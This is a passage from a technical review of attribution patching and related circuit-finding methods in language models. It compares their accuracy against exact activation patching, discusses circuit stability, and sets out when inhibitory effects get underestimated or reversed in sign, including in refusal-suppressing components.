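Zhang and Wang may also have tested a partial version of GIM. They followed the public implementation, but describe GIM only as removing a self-repair term from the backward pass through the softmax, and don't mention the frozen normalisation or the halved gradients.

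Even if Zhang and Wang's version of GIM was complete, their results would not contradict those from MIB. They compare GIM's scores with the effect of patching one head while the rest of the model stays unchanged, whereas MIB replaces all the edges outside a circuit at once. When components back each other up, a score that reflects their joint effect differs from the exact patching result for a single component but is useful for choosing a circuit. GIM is therefore unsuitable for measuring the effect of one particular head, and its success on MIB is not evidence that its individual scores are accurate.

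### Do better estimates of single effects give better circuits?

Exact patching of every edge should show how good a circuit can be when the estimates of individual edge effects contain no error. On the name task in GPT-2 small, its CPR of 2.30 was the best of any method in either paper's comparison. But Mueller and colleagues found that it did badly in Qwen2.5-0.5B, where its CMD was 0.49 on names and 0.36 on multiple choice, compared with 0.15 and 0.07 for EAP.

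The paper offers two explanations. The first is that exact patching was run on fewer examples because it takes so long. The second is that exact patching measures the effect of each edge separately, which may be a poor guide to the effect of removing many edges together. If the second explanation is right, more accurate versions of AtP would be of little use for finding circuits.

Zhang and Wang's tests favour the first. They scored each edge separately with five HVP steps to approximate its exact effect, and ran the official MIB evaluation. The table gives CPR, then CMD.

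| Task and model | EAP | EAP-IG | Five HVP steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names, GPT-2 small | 1.19 / 0.035 | 1.83 / 0.032 | 2.24 / 0.025 |
| Names, Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.27 / 0.041 | 1.64 / 0.019 | 1.76 / 0.018 |
| Names, Gemma-2-2B | 1.28 / 0.045 | 3.29 / 0.054 | 2.15 / 0.054 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.86 / 0.086 | 1.15 / 0.070 | 1.33 / 0.027 |
| Multiple choice, Gemma-2-2B | 1.47 / 0.071 | 1.58 / 0.078 | 1.97 / 0.051 |
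| Easy science, Gemma-2-2B | 1.43 / 0.037 | 1.60 / 0.043 | 1.94 / 0.017 |

Zhang and Wang report that their method beats both alternatives on both measures in five of six settings, and their results support this, though the margin on names in Qwen2.5-0.5B is small. In the remaining setting, names in Gemma-2-2B, EAP-IG has a much higher CPR and EAP has the lowest CMD.

In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a close approximation of each edge's separate effect therefore gave good circuits on both tasks where exact patching had given poor ones. Separate effects can't be a very poor guide in that model, so exact patching more likely did badly there because of the small number of examples.

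This table doesn't include GIM. Edin and colleagues found that GIM had a higher CPR than five HVP steps in five of six settings, and about the same CPR in the sixth, names in GPT-2. The CMD results were mixed. The two papers' numbers aren't fully comparable, since EAP's CPR on easy science questions in Gemma-2-2B is 1.43 in one and 1.08 in the other.

Zhang and Wang report that five HVP steps take 4.5 seconds for all the edges of GPT-2 on 100 examples. That speed is possible only if the edges share passes, so the timing probably isn't for the separate calculations that produced the table.

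Head 4.11 in GPT-2 small detects repeated names, and by exact patching it has the seventh-largest effect on the name task. AtP estimates that effect at 0.17 instead of 0.77, which drops the head to 27th place. One HVP step raises the estimate to 0.40 and the rank to 12th, so a circuit of the top 20 heads would include this head only with the correction. The correction also raised the agreement with exact patching on the top 20 heads from 95% to 100%.

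On the greater-than task in GPT-2, five HVP steps increased the overlap between the estimated top five heads and those found by exact patching from 70% to 83%. Closer agreement with exact patching doesn't show whether the resulting circuits are more faithful.

### How stable the circuits are

A circuit that depends on the choice of prompts or settings is weak evidence about the model, even if it passes a faithfulness test. Zhang and Wang cite a variance analysis of EAP-IG by Méloux, Peyrard and Portet (2026) as documenting instability when the prompts and the method's settings change.

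In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) measured how much circuits differ between examples of the same task. They applied EAP-IG and RelP to 1,000 examples of each of six tasks in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, and kept the top 10% of components for each example. They then calculated the share of each example's circuit made up of components that appear in at least half of the task's circuits.

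For attention heads and whole MLP layers, the median share was 88.6% with EAP-IG and 78.4% with RelP. For single MLP units, it was 3.9% with EAP-IG and 4.5% with RelP. Ablating the few units that recurred still damaged most tasks more than ablating random units.

The high figure for larger components is less reassuring than it looks, because EAP-IG selects mostly MLP layers. They made up 93.5% and 98.5% of the components in its circuits in the two Gemma 2 models. Gemma-2-2B has 234 components, of which 26 are MLP layers, so a circuit with 10% of the components has room for 23. A method that fills nearly all of those places with MLP layers will produce similar circuits whatever the prompt. EAP-IG's circuits are also not very specific to their tasks. Removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit, compared with 5.4 points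 for RelP.

The circuits differed more between methods than between tasks. EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had a Jaccard index (the number of shared components divided by the number in either circuit) of 0.23, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an index of 0.56. Both methods approximate the effects of patching, so at least one must rank many components wrongly by that standard. Agreement across prompts doesn't rule this out, because a method can make the same error on every prompt.

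Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patching*, try to make circuits more stable by doing without a second prompt. Their method, Spectral Circuit Analysis, has four steps:

1. Write several paraphrases of each prompt and average the gradient of the loss over them. The gradient here is with respect to the model's weights, not its activations.
2. Stack the averaged gradients of many prompts, separately for the attention heads and the MLP of each layer.
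3. Use a singular value decomposition to find the few directions that account for 95% of the variation in each stack.
4. Score each head or MLP matrix by its share of those directions, multiplied by how well the layer's gradients agree across prompts.

Paraphrases of a prompt share the task but differ in wording, so averaging over them should reduce the influence of the wording. On twelve tasks in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, the method matched or exceeded EAP and its variants, and its ten highest-ranked heads on the name task all belonged to the known circuit. To test the method, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues replaced the activations of only the top-ranked components and measured how quickly the metric moved away from its original value. This test differs from the faithfulness test described above.

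The method avoids one source of saturation because it scores a head by the matrices that produce its values and output, not those that produce its queries and keys. But it computes gradients on the unmodified prompts, so a head that works by changing later attention patterns can still get a low score if the later softmax is saturated. Its scores are also never negative, so a helpful head and an inhibitory head get the same score if their gradients have the same size and consistency.

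## How often inhibition is underestimated or given the wrong sign

According to the formulas, AtP will understate some inhibitory effects and reverse the sign of others, but the main comparisons with exact patching don't show how often this happens. Kramár and colleagues publish absolute values, Zhang and Wang average each head's absolute scores over the prompts before ranking the heads, and Rezaei Jafari and colleagues publish correlations. None of the three gives the share of estimates with the wrong sign or a separate error for inhibitory components. Tanyel and Ayvaz note that a 2025 review by Sharkey and colleagues lists the adequacy of the linear approximation as an open problem in interpretability.

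The correlation between estimated and exact effects does not show how often inhibition is underestimated or given the wrong sign. If every estimate is too high by 2, the correlation is perfect, yet every exact effect between −2 and 0 gets a positive estimate.

*Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) comes closer to a count. It compares signed gradient estimates with the exact effects of matching patches, on outputs about mathematics and health, and finds rank correlations of 0.994 and 0.933. The exact effects are positive in 27 cases and negative in 55, so labeling every effect negative would get 67% of the signs right. The paper therefore reports a balanced measure as well as plain accuracy. Studies of inhibition need the same precaution, because if most components in a circuit help, a method that labels every component helpful will look accurate.

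### When an error changes the sign

Let $E$ be the error of an estimate, so that $\Delta = \hat\Delta + E$. The estimate has the wrong sign exactly when $E$ points against $\hat\Delta$ and is larger than it:

$$E\,\hat\Delta < 0 \quad\text{and}\quad |E| > |\hat\Delta|$$

Here are three invented errors for the same estimate of +0.20:

| Error | Exact effect | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| +0.60 | +0.80 | AtP understates an inhibitory effect fourfold |
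| −0.10 | +0.10 | AtP overstates an inhibitory effect twofold |
| −0.50 | −0.30 | A helpful component looks inhibitory |

Errors can most easily reverse the sign of an estimate when the estimate is small, and both near-cancellation and successful suppression tend to produce small estimates. The reliability score approximates $|E|/|\hat\Delta|$, the size of the error relative to the estimate. A score above 1 means the sign may be wrong, but the score does not indicate the direction of the error.

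The condition also puts an upper limit on the number of sign flips in data that give only the size of errors. When the estimate and the exact effect have different signs, the error is larger than either, so the relative error exceeds 100% whichever is the denominator. In Zhang and Wang's sample of 3,600 estimates for heads and MLP units in Pythia-410M, about 16% had relative errors above 50%, so no more than that share can have the wrong sign. The true share is probably well below that, because some of these errors must lie between 50% and 100%, and others must point in the same direction as the estimate.

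A second limit comes from Zhang and colleagues, who patched all 14,336 MLP units in each of three layers of Gemma-2-9B, a gated model. AtP's absolute errors added up to between 1.4% and 1.8% of the total size of the exact effects, depending on the task. A unit with the wrong sign adds more to the sum of errors than to the sum of effects, so such units can account for at most 1.4% to 1.8% of the total effect size, on average over prompts and layers.

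An error of only 1.5% of the total is encouraging for the units themselves, but it suggests that they were measured after the gate, where AtP works best. The figure therefore doesn't cover the attention heads that open and close the gates. A single influential unit could still have the wrong sign, because with 14,336 units, 1.5% of the total is about 215 times the average unit's effect.

### Heads in GPT-2 small

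The best-documented underestimate is for head 4.11, whose effect on the name task AtP puts at less than a quarter of its true size. The head's reliability score is 1.32, high enough for a sign flip, but the HVP correction enlarges the estimate without changing its sign. Zhang and Wang observe that AtP tends to underestimate heads with large activations on the original prompt, because swapping the names then changes those activations a lot. They rank heads by the magnitude of their effects, so we can't tell from their figures whether AtP got the sign right for 4.11.

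Zhang and Wang call 4.11 a duplicate-token head, which would detect repeated names. In the circuit that Wang and colleagues mapped, it is a previous-token head, which attends from each token to the one before. Later heads use its output to recognise the repeated name, and the S-Inhibition Heads then steer attention away from that name. The effect of 4.11 thus passes through several softmaxes, which may explain the large error. This false negative is on the path that leads to suppression, but the head itself is not inhibitory under the logit difference, because suppressing the repeated name supports the right answer.

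A caption in Zhang and Wang's paper swaps the labels of two attention heads, calling 10.7 a name mover and 9.9 a negative name mover. Wang and colleagues found that 9.9 raises the logit of the right name and 10.7 lowers it. Nanda also treats 9.9 as distinct from the negative name movers, and reports that removing 9.9 raises the direct contribution of one of them to the logit, which means that head suppresses the right name less. The slip does not affect Zhang and Wang's numbers. It is easy to make because the two heads have similar attention patterns despite their opposite effects. On Zhang and Wang's example prompt, 10.7 puts 74% of its attention on the right name and 9.9 puts 85%.

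AtP should estimate the effects of the Negative Name Mover Heads well, because these heads sit in the last two layers and write directly to the output, so little later computation can make the response nonlinear. Nanda describes their effects as very negative and found that AtP estimates head outputs well in this model. Good estimates for these heads would be only weak evidence that AtP is accurate for inhibitors that work through later attention or MLP units.

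Backup heads change their attention when a name mover head stops working, and take over its job. According to Nanda, their nonlinear responses roughly cancel over the whole patch but are strong partway through. AtP uses the slope at one end, so it can give such a head a large estimate "even if not in the correct direction". Nanda considers this an advantage because it draws attention to redundant heads that exact patching would miss. But it could also make a backup head look strongly inhibitory when its exact effect is close to zero.

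### Reversed signs in a robot model

Wulff and Cangelosi found the clearest published sign flips in two robot-control models. They sampled 10,000 steps from recorded robot demonstrations and altered the written instructions in five ways, including replacing words with synonyms, naming objects that were not in the scene, and reversing directions such as "left" and "right". Their metric was a loss measuring how far the model's predicted motion was from the demonstrated motion. They patched the residual stream just after the attention step in each layer of the module that generates the movements.

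In GR00T N1.7, the attribution patching (AtP) estimates agreed closely with the exact effects, with a Pearson correlation of 0.946 and a rank correlation of 0.972. In $\pi_{0.5}$, the correlations were 0.089 and 0.097. The worst disagreement came from reversed directions, for which AtP predicted a larger positive effect than for any other change, while exact patching found a negative one. In layers 2, 3, 5 and 14, the estimates were between 0.0002 and 0.0013, while the exact effects ran from about −0.05 to −0.35, at least 38 times as large in magnitude.

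Wulff and Cangelosi suggest that reversed directions trigger a threshold or saturation effect. This would fit the formulas, but they did not test it. The reversals explain only part of the poor agreement. Without the directional prompts, the rank correlation in $\pi_{0.5}$ rose to 0.251, but the Pearson correlation was still only 0.097.

It is unclear whether AtP made helpful layers look harmful or the other way round, because Wulff and Cangelosi define an effect in two ways that have opposite signs. In one place, it is the change in loss when the original activation replaces the altered one. In another, they describe their estimates as the change when the altered activation replaces the original. If they had used one definition for AtP and the other for exact patching, every effect would appear reversed. Most do not, so the disagreement over directional words is probably real.

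### Components that suppress refusal

Inhibition matters in practice when the behaviour is a safety measure. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B to refuse harmful requests. They trained each model in three ways: on example responses, on examples with written reasoning, and on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. They then patched activations between 256 harmful prompts and 256 harmless ones, and measured the logit difference between the most likely refusal token and the most likely compliance token. They scaled the effects so that 1 means a patch completely reproduces the other prompt's behaviour, and a positive number means the component promotes refusal.

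Some of the strongest components turned out to suppress it. In at least three of the nine fine-tuned models, the component with the largest exact effect had a negative sign:

| Model and training | Component | Exact effect |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, example responses | Head 25 in layer 30 | −0.33 |
| Gemma-2-9B, written reasoning | MLP in layer 39 | −0.44 |
| Qwen3-8B, written reasoning | MLP in layer 31 | −0.36 |

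When the researchers resampled the prompts, each of these stayed among the top five components at least 98% of the time. A search that kept only components with positive effects would have missed the most influential one in each of the three models.

Nguyen and colleagues, citing Syed and colleagues, warn that a component's estimate can have the opposite sign from its exact effect. They mention sign flips "across many components", particularly in the MLPs of models trained on written reasoning, but give no number. They measured the exact effect of the MLP in each of the five most important layers of all nine models, which gives 45 pairs of estimate and exact effect. Sign flips could be counted from these pairs, since AtP had no part in choosing them. The attention heads are unsuitable for such a count because Nguyen and colleagues used AtP to pick the five most promising heads and measured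 only those, so any suppressing head with an estimate near zero was left out.

Whole MLP outputs are a plausible place for sign flips, because Zhang and Wang found a median error of 46% for them in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Nguyen and colleagues' own explanation, that AtP captures a component's direct effect but not its indirect effects, is less convincing. The gradient adds up every path from the component to the output, including those through later layers, but leaves out how the slopes along those paths change as the patch grows.

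### Errors that share a sign

If AtP's errors on a prompt mostly have the same sign, researchers can correct many of them at once. Guided-AP does this by measuring a small sample of units exactly and adding the sample's median error to the estimate for every unmeasured unit. In Gemma-2-9B, Zhang and colleagues sampled 64 MLP units in each layer and made another 192 exact measurements on the units with the largest estimates.

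For 43% to 51% of the combinations of prompt and layer, at least three-quarters of the errors had the same sign. If the signs were independent and random, a majority this large would practically never occur among more than 14,000 units.

The final normalisation may be one cause. In a simplified calculation, let the metric be $M = w \cdot x / \|x\|$, where $x$ is the residual stream and $w$ is a fixed vector, and let the patch add a vector $\delta$ at a right angle to $x$. To second order,

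$$M(x+\delta) - M(x) \approx \frac{w\cdot\delta}{\|x\|} - \frac{\|\delta\|^2}{2\|x\|^2}\,M(x)$$

When a patch lengthens the residual stream, normalisation shrinks everything in the stream, including the model's preference for the right answer. AtP captures the first term of the patch's effect but misses this second one, whose sign depends on the metric $M$ in the base run and not on what the patch does. If $M$ is positive, the exact effects of these patches are all slightly lower than AtP's estimates. Some weakly helpful components therefore look inhibitory under exact patching, but no inhibitory component looks helpful.

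Guided-AP's average error was 17% to 26% lower than verification's, but part of that gain depends on numerical precision. When Zhang and colleagues scored the same estimates against exact effects whose final step they had recomputed more precisely, the gain fell to between 10% and 23%. When they also used the more precise values for the sample and the verified units, it was 16% to 25%. Much of the drop therefore came from rounding in the exact measurements, and the shared error is not just an artefact of that rounding. In larger models, the gain before any rescoring was 11% to 24% for Qwen3-14B and 14% to 18% for Qwen3-32B.

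The median error has to come from a sample that represents ordinary units. When Zhang and colleagues took it from the units with the largest estimates instead, the average error rose in eight of nine settings and nearly doubled for two of the three tasks in Gemma-2-9B.

A lower average error does not guarantee more correct signs. Adding an offset changes the sign of every estimate that is smaller than the offset and opposite to it. Sometimes this repairs a sign and sometimes it breaks one, as in this invented example with a median error of −0.003:

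| Exact effect | AtP | AtP plus the offset | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.200 | −0.197 | −0.200 | Better |
| +0.050 | +0.053 | +0.050 | Better |
| −0.001 | +0.002 | −0.001 | Sign repaired |
| +0.002 | +0.002 | −0.001 | Sign broken |
| 0.000 | 0.000 | −0.003 | An effect appears from nowhere |

The total error falls by a third, but the number of wrong signs among the four real effects stays at one. Zhang and colleagues measured average error and how many of the ten largest effects each method found. Neither measure reveals such changes. After such a correction, the sign of an unmeasured effect is unreliable unless the effect is clearly larger than the offset.

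For averages over many prompts, Guided-AP bases its correction on a component's average error on earlier prompts. Zhang and colleagues prove that this helps only if the correction has the same sign as the true average error and is less than twice its size. The overall pattern looks favourable because, after averaging over prompts, 90% to 98% of the total error across heads, by size, has the same sign. On factual prompts, the correction removed most of the error.

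On name prompts in Qwen2.5-7B, however, the learned correction made the error in the average effects 52% larger. Zhang and colleagues suspect selection bias, because they had measured heads mainly on the prompts where the estimates were largest. If AtP overstates a head's effect on a few prompts and is accurate on the rest, the overstated prompts are the most likely to be measured exactly. The learned correction is then too large for the other prompts, and it can reverse the sign of an average that was correct.

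### Checking a claim of inhibition

Since neither AtP nor its corrections guarantee a sign, a claim that a component is inhibitory needs exact measurements. A reasonable procedure has five steps:

1. State the metric, the base prompt and the meaning of a positive effect. Record the logits of the right and wrong answers separately, because a component that promotes the wrong answer lowers their difference just as one that suppresses the right answer does.
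2. Choose candidates by the absolute size of their estimates. Add components that write to a saturated head or a switched-off unit, and a random sample of the rest.
3. Patch each candidate exactly in both directions.
4. Repeat this on many pairs of prompts. Report the average signed effect and the share of pairs on which it is positive.
5. Publish each estimate next to the exact effect, and count the sign flips among effects above a stated size.

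Patching in both directions is necessary because removing inhibition and adding it test different things. If the metric measures how strongly the model favours the base prompt's correct answer in both runs, patching the source activation into the base run should raise it by removing the suspected inhibition. Patching the base activation into the source run should lower it by adding the inhibition. Nanda explains the difference with logical circuits. If either of two components is enough to produce a result, adding one produces it, but removing one has no effect. If the result needs both, removing one destroys it, but adding one has no effect.

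If two heads each hold an MLP unit off and neither is active in the source run, removing one head's output from the base run changes almost nothing, because the other still holds the unit off. Adding that output to the source run switches the unit off and shows the full effect. If the inhibition appears only on removal, the source run may lack whatever would have switched the unit on. An effect in only one direction can still be genuine, but the claim should state the context in which it holds. If neither direction shows an effect and the researcher suspects a backup, the next test is to patch the suspected components together.

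The random sample in the second step gives an estimate of the sign-flip rate, which the main comparisons do not provide. If 300 randomly chosen components show no sign flip, the true rate is below 1% with 95% confidence. The sample should exclude components with negligible effects, because they are numerous and their signs hardly matter.

A full count is practical for attention heads. On factual prompts in Qwen3-8B, Zhang and colleagues made 1,600 exact measurements in 14 seconds, each about 15 times as fast as a Hessian-vector product. At that rate, patching all 1,152 heads in both directions takes about 20 seconds per pair of prompts, or just over half an hour for 100 pairs.
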